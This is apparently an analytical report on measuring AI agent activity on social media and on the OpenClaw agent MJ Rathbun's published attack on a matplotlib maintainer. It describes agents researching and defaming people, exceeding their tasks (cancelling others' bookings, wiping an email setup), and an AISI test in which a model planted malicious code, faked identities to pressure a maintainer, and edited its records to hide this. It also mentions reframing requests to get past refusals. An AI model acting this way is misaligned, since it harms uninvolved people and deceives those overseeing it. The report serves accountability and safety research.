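OpenAI and Anthropic see the prompts sent to their models, so they can often tell whether a person asked for ten posts or software asked for the next action, attached a posting tool, and sent the same kind of request half an hour later.

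OpenAI and Anthropic both published misuse reports in 2026. OpenAI named the campaign against American data centres "Data Center Bandwagon". According to TechRadar, the users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, often asked for the results in English, and used VPNs to get around the restrictions on mainland China. Anthropic's report covers the nine influence operations mentioned earlier.

These are counts of cases, and one case can be a single user or a network of hundreds of accounts. The nine cases from roughly nine months are those Anthropic found and chose to describe, so the count doesn't mean that one begins each month. The providers also see only the use of their own models, so their counts leave out the campaigns in the *Times* investigation.

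As with fake reviews, AI-written text is poor evidence that an agent was involved. The data centre posts would have looked the same whether a person pasted them from ChatGPT or an agent published them, so even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't tell which had happened. It would also miss an agent that only likes posts and follows accounts.

AI providers' information is most useful when combined with a platform's. Meta found the Russian network of invented experts after OpenAI, which could see what the users were asking for, shared information with it. Meta could see where the results ended up.

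### Moltbook, where the accounts are supposed to be agents

People were behind much of the activity on Moltbook, which opened in January 2026 with a rule that people may only watch. Under that rule every account is in principle an agent, but telling which posts came from agents acting alone was about as difficult as it is anywhere else.

Moltbook's registration figures were the first to look doubtful. Within days of the launch, the security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to the public. It listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. The site had no effective limit on sign-ups, and Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, said he had used a single agent to register 500,000 accounts. Moltbook also had no way to check that a registered agent was an AI, and a person could post through the same interface with a few lines of code.

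The volume of posts was no more reliable. At one point Moltbook received 4,999 posts in one minute, about 83 a second. No group of people typed those, so they are good evidence of automation, but they are much weaker evidence that agents decided to say something. A short script can submit the same sentence thousands of times without a language model. Anyone who measured Moltbook's activity by counting posts would have recorded that minute as an extraordinary burst of conversation.

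Ning Li tried to separate the agents from the people in *The Moltbook Illusion*, a 2026 paper that relies on timing. OpenClaw at that time woke each agent at regular intervals through its heartbeat, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals. An owner who steps in to prompt it disturbs the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

CV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap)

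The coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between an account's posts is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes give a CV of about 0.02, while gaps of 2, 5, 240 and 3 minutes give about 1.6. Li treated accounts with a CV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans.

By this measure, about 15% of the active accounts were autonomous, about 55% showed human influence, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral episodes, including posts in which agents seemed to found a religion or turn against humanity, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts had written about a third of all comments. A 44-hour shutdown of the site allowed a partial check on the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. The accounts Li had classed as human-influenced tended to come back first, as one would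 expect if people were paying close attention to them.

The method makes mistakes in both directions. A person running a script on an even schedule can look like an autonomous agent, and an agent that answers each mention as it arrives can look human-influenced because it posts irregularly, even if no one prompted it. "Human-influenced" also covers everything from an owner suggesting a topic to one dictating the post word for word. The 55% is therefore not a count of impostors, though it does make it hard to read Moltbook's most famous posts as spontaneous machine behaviour.

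People had a reason to pose as agents on Moltbook, because a sinister post attracted far more attention if readers thought a machine had written it. On Reddit or X, an operator usually wants the agent to pass for a person. Once someone complains about an abusive post, however, an operator who wrote it by hand may prefer to say that the agent did, and many readers on Moltbook believed such claims without any evidence.

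### Why removals don't give a share

Suppose that every account Reddit removes really is a bot. The number of bots on the site would still be unknown, because it depends on how long each one survives. If bots arrive at a steady rate and Reddit eventually removes them all,

B = a × t

where B is the number of bots on the site at any moment, a is the number that arrive each day and t is the average number of days before removal. In a steady state the number removed each day equals the number arriving, so a is 100,000. If Reddit catches the average bot within an hour, about 4,200 are active at any moment. If it takes 30 days, there are 3 million. The same announcement fits both, and bots that Reddit never catches would come on top.

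This also explains how Facebook could remove more accounts in a year than it had users. Most of the removed accounts probably lasted minutes. A rise in removals can come from more bots, better detection or a single purge of old accounts. According to PPC Land, Meta's totals may similarly reflect strict enforcement, a large underlying problem or both.

Removal counts also include mistakes. Meta puts its enforcement precision, the share of actions that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook in the first half of 2026. At that rate, about one action in eleven is an error, although the figure is an average across Meta's enforcement and may not apply to fake accounts. A platform that looks specifically for chatbots will probably remove some people who write stiffly or reply very fast, and its published total will include them.

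Even a perfect count of bots would include many accounts that aren't run by consumer AI agents. The dormant accounts in Pakistan were bots by any ordinary definition, but they didn't need a language model. The Israeli commenting accounts did use one, but as part of a system that a company had built and supervised, which is quite different from a hobbyist using OpenClaw. To count consumer agents separately, a platform would have to know what software controls an account and who runs it, and it usually sees neither.

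Companies also choose what to publish and when. X drew attention to 200 accounts out of 200,000 during a heated argument about data centres, and the ones that Linvill could trace had not posted since January. Digg gave its number while explaining why it was closing. Meta, according to VAB, hasn't included false and duplicate accounts in its filings with the US securities regulator since 2023, which leaves its own transparency pages as the main public source. This doesn't make the numbers false, but a company that saw little agent activity, or a lot that it couldn't stop, would have less reason to announce it, so the published cases can't be treated as representative.

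Changes in method will make trends harder to follow. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that, from its next reports, it would use AI tools to measure how common violating content is. The new measurements may well be better, but if a figure jumps in late 2026, readers will need to know whether agents have spread or the new tools recognise more of them.

### What data would answer the question

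A usable figure would need a definition, such as the share of accounts active in a given week on which a language model chose and published at least one post, reply or vote without a person approving it. This definition would include a person's real account with an agent attached, but exclude an account whose owner pastes in text from a chatbot.

The platform would then draw a random sample of active accounts and investigate each one, instead of starting from those its filters had already caught. If about 1% of accounts were agents, a sample of roughly 9,500 would be enough to estimate the share to within 0.2 percentage points, provided that investigators classified every account correctly.

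They wouldn't, and when agents are rare the errors matter a great deal. If p is the share of sampled accounts that a test flags, s is the share of real agents that it catches and f is the share of other accounts that it flags by mistake, the true share is

π = (p − f) / (s − f)

If a test catches 70% of agents and flags 3% of the accounts in a sample, the true share of agents depends on how often the test wrongly flags other accounts. The share is about 2.9% if it wrongly flags 1% of them and about 1.5% if it wrongly flags 2%. If it wrongly flags 3%, the result is compatible with there being no agents in the sample. Readers therefore can't estimate the true share from the 3% figure unless the platform also publishes the test's error rates. To measure those rates, the platform would need accounts whose status it already knew, such as those of volunteers who agree to run agents on the site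 and others who agree not to.

The platform should publish agents' share of posts and views as well as their share of accounts, because the three can differ widely. If 1% of accounts are agents and each posts 100 times as often as a person, agents write about half of all posts. If hardly anyone sees those posts, as with the accounts Linvill found, agents' share of views could be close to zero. A platform could therefore be right that 99% of its accounts are human while a user is right to complain about automated replies.

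Separating consumers from companies would also require knowing how many accounts each operator controls. Platforms can estimate this from shared devices, payment details and sign-up data, as Meta did with the Nigerian network. Model providers could help by reporting how many of their customers connect a model to tools that post on social media, and how many of those posts go out without approval. With suitable privacy protection, a provider and a platform could also match the time a model called a posting tool with the time the post appeared.

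Matching would miss agents on open models that people run at home. To detect those, the platform would have to rely on its own signals, such as timing, browser behaviour and checks that a user is human. It would also have to report how often such agents go undetected, which it could measure by running some itself.

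## An agent's attack on a software maintainer, February 2026

One account is enough to harass someone, so counts of removed accounts are little help in understanding harassment. In the best-documented case, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's posts and GitHub activity are public, and its anonymous operator later published a statement. The operator's logs are not public, and most of the detailed analysis comes from Shambaugh himself.

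| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 31 | Someone creates the agent's GitHub account |
| February 10 | The agent submits a code change to matplotlib, and Shambaugh rejects it |
| February 11 | The agent publishes its attack, a second post about the quarrel, and an apology |
| February 12 | Shambaugh publishes his account, and the story tops the forum Hacker News |
| February 13 | Ars Technica covers the story, using quotations that Shambaugh never wrote |
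| About February 17 | The operator comes forward anonymously |

### The rejected code change

Shambaugh, an engineer in Denver, helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing graphs. People download it about 130 million times a month, according to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of his four posts about the case. Anyone can propose a change to the code, and volunteers decide whether to accept it. By early 2026 the volunteers were getting so many poor AI-written proposals that they required any new code to have a human involved who could show that they understood it.

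The agent, MJ Rathbun, looked for bugs in scientific software and tried to fix them. It shared its name with a zoologist who had studied crustaceans, and Willison noticed that its profile had the crab and lobster emoji associated with OpenClaw. It also said openly that it was an agent, so it wasn't posing as a person when it later harassed the maintainer.

The proposed change was small. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) describes how the agent replaced one way of stacking columns of numbers with a faster one in three files. In the agent's own test, the operation took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, or 36% less time. But the maintainers had marked the task as a "good first issue" to reserve it for people new to the project. Shambaugh closed the proposal with a short note that the task was for human contributors.

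The agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It then posted a link under the closed proposal, addressed to Shambaugh, who found it the next morning. Accounts differ on how quickly the agent reacted. Longterm Wiki gives 30 to 40 minutes, another reconstruction gives about five hours, and the agent wrote that everything from its submission to the public quarrel had taken two hours.

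### What the post said and got wrong

The agent argued that Shambaugh had rejected its code because he was insecure and felt threatened by AI. It accused him of protecting a "little fiefdom" and of prejudice against AI. To support the charge, it searched his GitHub record and found at least seven of his own speed improvements that matplotlib had accepted. One had made some code 25% faster, and the agent asked why that was welcome when its own 36% improvement was not. It also looked up his personal blog and hobby projects, and used them to argue that he was better than this.

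The comparison sounds reasonable only if one ignores the purpose of the task. Shambaugh explained in his second post that he had found and measured the possible speed-up himself, then written up the solution so that a beginner could learn by making the change. This took him longer than making the change himself would have. If an agent finishes the task in minutes, a beginner can no longer learn from it. Another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, gave further reasons for the rule in the same thread, explaining that reviewers' time is scarce and that whoever runs an agent should review its code before submitting it.

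The agent also insisted that nothing was wrong with the code. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone. The agent could not have known that when it wrote the post, but it had access to the explanation about newcomers.

The agent had no evidence about Shambaugh's motives. Shambaugh also wrote that it had presented invented details as facts, but he didn't list them, so it is hard to judge how much of the agent's post was false. He called the post defamatory in his own posts, but a month later he told an actuaries' magazine that he did not consider it libellous, because the untrue parts were not seriously damaging (Weiss, 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*).

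The agent's second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), describes the attack in the style of an engineer's work log. Under the heading "Counterattack", the agent recorded that it had written, published and linked to a "scathing" post. It listed the commands it had used to "research the target". One fetched Shambaugh's profile, and another searched for everything he had opened in matplotlib's tracker. The agent noted that the link in its first comment was broken and that it had deleted and reposted the comment. The lessons it listed included "Research is weaponizable", and its next steps included watching whether Shambaugh responded.

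### The apology and the effects on Shambaugh

GitHub users gave the agent's comment linking to the attack 245 thumbs-down reactions and seven thumbs-up. Later on February 11, the agent published a third post, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", acknowledging that it had broken the project's code of conduct. In the thread, it called its earlier response "inappropriate and personal". It left the attack online when it apologised and continued submitting code to other projects.

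By the next day, the attack was on the first page of Google results for Shambaugh's name, he told the Washington radio station WTOP (*Are you ready for AI to defame you online?*, 2026). He said the post had made him laugh, and he told Weiss it hadn't bothered him personally. He was more worried about what other people would think of it. For example, an employer might ask a chatbot to look into a job applicant, and the chatbot might find the post and report that the applicant was controversial.

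Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog without reading his account or the full thread. This was only an impression, and some of those commenters may have just thought that good code should be accepted from anyone. Still, it suggests that the agent's post could persuade people who saw only one side.

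Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He wrote in his third post, *Forensics and More Fallout* (2026), that he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, so he never feared that an enraged stranger might come after him. Someone who thought an obsessive person had written the agent's post would have had a much worse week. Shambaugh had also removed his personal information from data brokers and frozen his credit reports before the attack, and he could spend hours on a public reply.

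On February 13 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the attack that attributed several made-up quotations to Shambaugh's blog. His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had fabricated them and called this a serious failure of the site's standards. The site retracted the article and fired its senior AI reporter, according to the OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026).

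Shambaugh thought Ars Technica's response showed accountability working as it should. Readers knew which publication had made the mistake, a reporter took responsibility, and the site had a reputation to repair. At that point nobody had taken responsibility for MJ Rathbun.

### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, in a statement on the agent's blog. Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had installed OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept the agent away from their own files, and had given it separate accounts.

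The operator had told the agent to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. They had also told it to schedule its own jobs to check for mentions and reply to them, and to blog often about its work and its dealings with people on GitHub, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

After that, the operator said, they mostly sent replies of five to ten words. They asked what code the agent had fixed or whether the blog had anything new. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator said that they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was published. One line of the statement says that they "did tell it what to say", but they very likely left out the word "not", since the lines before and after it are denials.

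When the agent told its operator about the angry reaction, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". The operator reported no other response. The agent ran for six more days, and the operator did not explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

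The operator also said they had switched between several models from different providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. This may have been for privacy, but it also left the providers' copies of the prompts, which an operator can't edit, spread across several companies. No outsider knows which model wrote the attack.

### The configuration file

The operator published what they said was the agent's SOUL.md. It begins by describing the agent as important and a "scientific programming God", followed by instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. The passage that most closely matches the attack, headed "Don't stand down", instructs the agent not to let humans or other AIs bully or intimidate it, and to push back when necessary.

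The file contains no instruction to retaliate, investigate people or write about anyone by name. One line calls for charm over cruelty, and the section called "The Only Real Rule" forbids being an asshole and leaking private information. That rule ends with "Everything else is fair game", which leaves much to the model's judgement. The file also doesn't tell the agent to check with the operator before acting in public, a precaution that OpenClaw's current default file includes.

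The blogger Theahura, in *Tech Things* (2026), thought that the lines about being a god and about free speech might have provoked the agent's behavior, but called the configuration file very tame. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it looked. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt that gets around its safety training, and the file contained none. He told Weiss that the agent had not gone far outside its instructions. The file gave it a proud and combative character to play, and the internet has many examples of how such people react to rejection.

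The agent may have written some of the file. The operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" and the free speech line were added or changed, and that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Several lines have the spelling mistakes of a human writer, including "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read like AI text. The agent published a matching copy of the file, without the last few lines, but wrote that it didn't know whether it or someone else had written the file. An earlier, dated version would settle the matter. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, but the operator published only one version.

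### Shambaugh's three explanations

While the story was still spreading, outsiders could not tell whether an agent had acted alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* noted that MJ Rathbun might be a person pretending to be an AI. After the operator's statement, Shambaugh, the target of the attack, set out three explanations and estimated the odds of each by judgement rather than calculation. The right-hand column below, added by this report, applies the four levels of operator involvement to each explanation.

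| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Operator's involvement in the post |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted alone, following a combative file that the operator had written | 75%, together with the next row | Careless |
| The agent acted alone, after rewriting the file itself | Included in the 75% | Careless, or closer to unforeseeable |
| The operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | Instructed or tolerated |
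| A person wrote the post, or prompted it in an ordinary chat, and posed as an agent | 5% | The person's own act, with no malfunction |

Shambaugh thought the truth probably lay between the first two rows, with the operator writing some of the file, the agent adding to it, and nobody watching closely. His evidence included the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity around the attack, the speed of the research, and the difference in style between the agent's posts and the operator's. He also thought a troll would probably have followed up with more attacks, but the agent apologised instead.

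To support the second explanation, he pointed out that nobody could verify an anonymous statement and that the operator had good reason to play down their part. The operator could have messaged the agent at any time during those 59 hours. They then waited almost a week to come forward, which seems odd if the attack was an accident that horrified them. He gave the third explanation some weight because no earlier attack of this kind was known and because people had often posed as agents on Moltbook.

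Shambaugh mostly believed the operator, which is some evidence for the operator's account, since a target might be expected to blame a person rather than a program. But he had already written in his first post that there was probably no human telling the agent to do this, so the operator's statement agreed with his public position. Someone who started out more sceptical could put the odds of a directed attack well above 20% on the same evidence.

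Shambaugh argues that whether the operator wanted the attack matters less than people think, because either way one person can now produce targeted harassment with little effort. That's a fair point about the danger to future targets, but the operator's intent matters a good deal more for blame and prevention. Safer default settings might keep an agent from drifting into a feud, but they won't stop an operator who wants the agent to harass someone.

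### How far the operator was involved

If the operator's account is true, they didn't order the attack, but they were careless. They gave a combative agent a public blog and told it to reply to people without asking the operator first. They had also told it to blog about its interactions on GitHub, so a post about the rejection was within its instructions. Only the personal attack went beyond them.

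An operator can expect trouble from an agent that is meant to push back, talks to strangers all day and never has its work reviewed, even without predicting a particular essay. This operator could argue that nobody could have foreseen such a post, since Shambaugh knew of no earlier case and the file includes an instruction not to be an asshole. But the use of an isolated machine and separate accounts shows that the operator had thought about what a misbehaving agent might do to them, and they took no comparable precaution for the maintainers it would deal with.

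The agent may have edited its own file, which helps the operator's defense a little, because the attack would have been harder to foresee if the agent had turned a polite file into a belligerent one overnight. But this agent had been running for at least several days, and the published file includes an instruction to tell the user about any change. An operator who read the file from time to time would have found any lines the agent had added.

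After the attack, the operator went from being careless to tolerating what the agent had done. The agent had told them about the negative reaction, so they knew something had gone wrong, but they sent one short rebuke and left it running. They could also have deleted the post, since they were able to publish their own statement on the same blog. This doesn't prove that they wanted Shambaugh attacked, but the defense "I did not instruct it" covers only the hours before publication, not the six days afterwards when they could have acted.

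Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a record. By the time he published his fourth post, the agent was no longer active on GitHub.

### What agents change about harassment

In *Generative AI as a Vector for Harassment and Harm*, the criminologist Sameer Hinduja (2023) argued that the time, creativity and effort needed to write abusive messages by hand had limited their impact, and that automation removed this limit. He wrote this almost three years before OpenClaw, when the danger was still mostly hypothetical. Unlike the text generators of that time, an agent can also choose whom to write about, look them up and publish the result.

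The biggest change is probably that an agent can research its target. A chatbot can write an insult, but someone still has to find out what will hurt. MJ Rathbun, apparently without help, found seven of Shambaugh's accepted changes and used them to accuse him of hypocrisy. Most people wouldn't do that much research over a rejected code change, and few would go on to read the target's hobby pages, although all the material was public and an angry person could have collected it in an evening. Shambaugh worries more about people who have reused the same username for years, since an agent could connect accounts that they assumed were separate.

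Shambaugh suggested that one person with a hundred agents could reach thousands of people, while a harasser working by hand could seriously harm only a few. He told Weiss that the legal system is built for offenders with a single-digit number of targets. No one has demonstrated harassment on that scale with agents, and IntelEye's experience suggests it would be difficult.

In *Thinking Through Generative AI Harms Among Users on Online Platforms*, Hinduja (2023) pointed out that AI-made accounts can also spread abuse written by people, by liking, sharing and commenting on it in large numbers. This fake engagement may bring a cruel post to thousands of people instead of a dozen, and the target may believe that hundreds of strangers agree with it.

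It is harder to judge from this case how persistent an agent would be. An agent that runs on a schedule and keeps a log could return to the same person every day for months. MJ Rathbun listed watching Shambaugh among its next steps, but it apologised the same day and, as far as anyone knows, never attacked him again. Another agent in the same position might have continued, because whether an agent stops depends on its model, its instructions and what it reads next.

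The cost would rarely put anyone off. A researched attack of a thousand words would cost more than the fifth of a cent assumed earlier for a comment, but far less than several hours of a person's time. The operator also doesn't have to stay angry, or even know that a quarrel is going on.

Commercial models offer some protection by refusing harmful requests. Shambaugh wrote that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked through their websites, but he didn't report a systematic test. An operator might get around a refusal by asking for a passionate protest against discrimination, which is how MJ Rathbun presented its post. With an open model whose safeguards have been weakened, the operator wouldn't need to disguise the request.

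### Deliberate cases

Very few cases of someone deliberately using an agent to bully a particular person have been publicly documented, and none in nearly as much detail as the MJ Rathbun case. The operator in that case denies intending to use the agent this way, and the target mostly believes the denial. The only similar incident that editors selected for the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* is Ars Technica's false quotations, which came out of the same story.

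Harassment by people using generative AI without an agent is much better documented. Hsu (2025), in *A.I. Is Making Death Threats Way More Realistic*, reported on the activist Caitlin Roper, who received AI-made pictures of herself hanging from a noose and on fire. The harassers needed an image generator and an account to post from. Roper was traumatised, despite years of experience with online abuse. An agent could have automated the posting, but that would not have made the pictures more frightening.

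A reader commenting on Shambaugh's blog described something closer to deliberate use of agents. She wrote that a stalker had programmed about 300 bots with her personal information to insult her, and that she had closed accounts to escape them. Nobody has verified this, and it is unclear from the comment whether the bots used a language model or repeated prepared insults.

The lack of confirmed cases could mean that few people use agents to harass others. Most harassers don't need an agent, and setting one up takes more work than typing an insult. It could also mean that such cases are hard to recognise. Shambaugh knew that an agent had attacked him because its website identified it as an AI. A harasser would more likely tell an agent to pose as one or more people, and the target would then report what looked like ordinary abuse from strangers.

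## Telling a malfunction from an instruction

Nobody outside the case has been able to establish whether MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack on Shambaugh. The operator's story is at least possible, because other agents have harmed or tried to harm people without being told to. In a few of those cases, investigators had a full record of the agent's actions and its operator's instructions.

### Malfunctions with and without good records

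Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up the AI agent OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. He had it email him a news digest at 5:30 every morning, which worked, and then gave it access to iMessage. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), the agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts.

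Boyd is the only source for this account, but it is easy to believe because he and his wife received most of the messages and he had nothing to gain from them. He blamed the software, which he called "half-baked". It isn't clear whether the model initiated each message or an ordinary programming fault sent them in a loop.

The laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues has better records, including raw logs. In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked the agent, Ash, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash revealed that the secret existed, but not what it was, and the researcher pressed it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and described resetting its whole email setup as the "nuclear" option. It had her confirm twice, then did the reset. Ash lost access to its mail and never properly checked that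 the secret was gone.

The owner had ordered none of this. Someone else had pushed Ash into it step by step, and the chat log shows where the request came from. An owner who saw only the broken email setup might have concluded that Ash had wrecked its own tools for no reason.

Sometimes the available evidence doesn't include the operator's request. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent's message to its user about an Australian gym's booking site. The agent had found that the site let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It tried this on the first person on a waiting list and reported that its user had moved from fourth place to third. The quotation doesn't show what the user had asked for. Either "get me into that class" or "get the others off the list" could have led to this message, but the user would deserve much more blame for the second request.

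### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The best-documented case of unprompted misconduct comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced models. In July 2026, AISI had agents try to find a protected piece of data in a practice network, running the challenge 122 times across seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The public can't access the models in that configuration.

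Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge inside the practice network and turned to a public software project that it had wrongly connected with the test. It submitted malicious code, looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found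 no resulting harm.

While pursuing a different goal, an agent invented people to vouch for a proposal. This is a small-scale form of fake engagement, one of the common kinds of misuse. AISI said it had never instructed the agent to deceive anyone. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

In some runs, AISI's prompts also wrongly told the agent that the intended route to the solution was off limits. According to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said this mistake made the challenge very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But the agent also went outside the test in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake is only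 part of the explanation.

AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis on October 23. In AISI's, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulation with no internet connection to recreate the moment just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked every time. When the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. They then added a section that told it outright not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

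This makes some malfunction claims more believable, because an agent may break a clear prohibition that its operator wrote. But the researchers point out that operators usually put such rules in the main instructions, not in a summary of earlier work, so the 3 in 25 figure may not apply to a rule in a configuration file.

The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less. Some of the low figures may understate the risk, because Anthropic's newer models often recognised that they were in a test of their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was getting were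 fabricated.

These percentages don't apply directly to an agent that answers mentions on X, because every run was a hard security task in which earlier attempts had already failed. But the differences between models are large enough that anyone assessing a malfunction claim should find out early which model the agent used.

AISI's malfunction claim is unusually well supported. AISI had complete transcripts, including the model's reasoning, and let some Anthropic researchers read them unredacted. Anthropic had a commercial reason to blame AISI's instructions, and it did point out the mistake in them, but it still called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning the model had not acted as its makers intended. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review separately. A hobbyist running an agent on a rented server can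 rarely offer similar evidence.

### Who holds the evidence

In an ordinary dispute, the evidence is scattered, and the operator controls much of it.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Could the operator forge or delete it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and transcripts on the agent's computer | Operator | Yes, both |
| Configuration file and its earlier versions | Operator, and sometimes a backup service | Yes, unless an outsider has dated copies |
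| Timing of public activity | Platform, and anyone who saved a copy | Can delete posts or schedule them to create a pattern, but can't change the platform's own timestamps |
| Prompts stored by the model provider | Provider, if it keeps them | No, but can avoid creating them by running an open model at home |
| What the operator did after learning of the harm | Platform, target and public for visible steps; operator for the rest | Can't easily backdate visible steps, but can lie about when they learned of the harm |

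The prompts are the most direct evidence. If they contain an order to insult someone, the malfunction claim fails. If they don't, the operator may still have given the order elsewhere, or removed it before publishing the transcript. A complete transcript is harder to fake than a statement, because every entry has to match what the agent did in public, including its searches and failed attempts. But the operator can use a language model to help forge one.

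A configuration file is much more useful as evidence with its edit history, because a line about fighting back suggests something different if the operator wrote it in January than if the agent added it the night before the attack. File dates on the operator's own computer don't help much, since the operator can change them.

The model provider may have a better history of the configuration file than the operator does. OpenClaw sends the file to the model repeatedly, so the provider's stored prompts would contain a series of dated copies. These prompts could also help show who made a change. If the agent edited the file, the transcript should show it using its file-writing tool just before the new line first appears. If there is no such step, a person probably typed the line.

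A search of stored transcripts can cover hundreds of millions of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but it overlooked a set that contained the fourth, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automated scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

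The search shows that a provider can find a few incidents in an enormous record, and that a first search can miss one. A provider that reports finding no order should also say which records it searched. Those transcripts came from Anthropic's own research, testing and training, so the search doesn't show what the company keeps about its customers or what it would disclose in a dispute.

An operator's response after learning of the harm is often public. Boyd shut his agent down and changed its code, according to BitcoinEthereumNews' *OpenClaw AI agent goes rogue, spamming users after iMessage access granted*. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of discovering the attack, and later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. MJ Rathbun's operator sent one short rebuke and left the agent running for six days.

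Leaving the agent running after the attack is better evidence that the operator tolerated the attack than that they ordered it. An operator who never wanted the attack might leave the agent running out of curiosity. Shambaugh thinks that is what happened, and Slashdot quotes him as saying the operator was "too interested in seeing their social experiment play out" to stop it. An operator who did order an attack might shut the agent down at once, to look responsible or to get rid of the logs.

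### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

An agent's own account may not reliably show whether someone told it to act. Shambaugh quotes a later comment in which MJ Rathbun wrote that it had received guidance not to waste effort arguing with maintainers, and that this guidance came only after the attack. If true, this would show that the operator was still giving it instructions. But the agent also indicated that it had deployed itself and given itself the guidance. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against relying on it.

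The AISI experiments give a more general reason for caution. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, every model in this comparison sometimes gave invalid reasons for concluding that he was simulated, and Mythos 5 did so most often. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid reasons the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that would have let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", but acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect.

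An operator could publish an agent's explanation that looks sincere but is wrong. The agent may also no longer have the relevant conversation in its context, and can then only construct an answer from its notes.

Altered records are ambiguous for a similar reason. A gap in the logs may be a cover-up by the operator, or the agent may have caused it. Mythos 5 edited its own public activity when someone challenged it, and Ash disabled its email at another person's request. Investigators need to find out who or what made the change before they hold it against the operator.

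### How much each piece should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence that falls short of proof. In terms of odds, it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how likely an explanation seemed before a piece of evidence came in, and the posterior odds how likely it seems afterwards. Here the explanation is "not instructed", meaning that the operator neither ordered the act nor did it by hand. The likelihood ratio is

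likelihood ratio = P(evidence if not instructed) / P(evidence if instructed)

where "instructed" also covers acts that the operator did by hand. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally likely either way and shouldn't change anyone's mind. A ratio above 1 supports the operator, and a ratio below 1 counts against them.

Suppose an observer starts with even odds and gets three pieces of evidence in turn. The ratios in this example are assumptions, not measurements.

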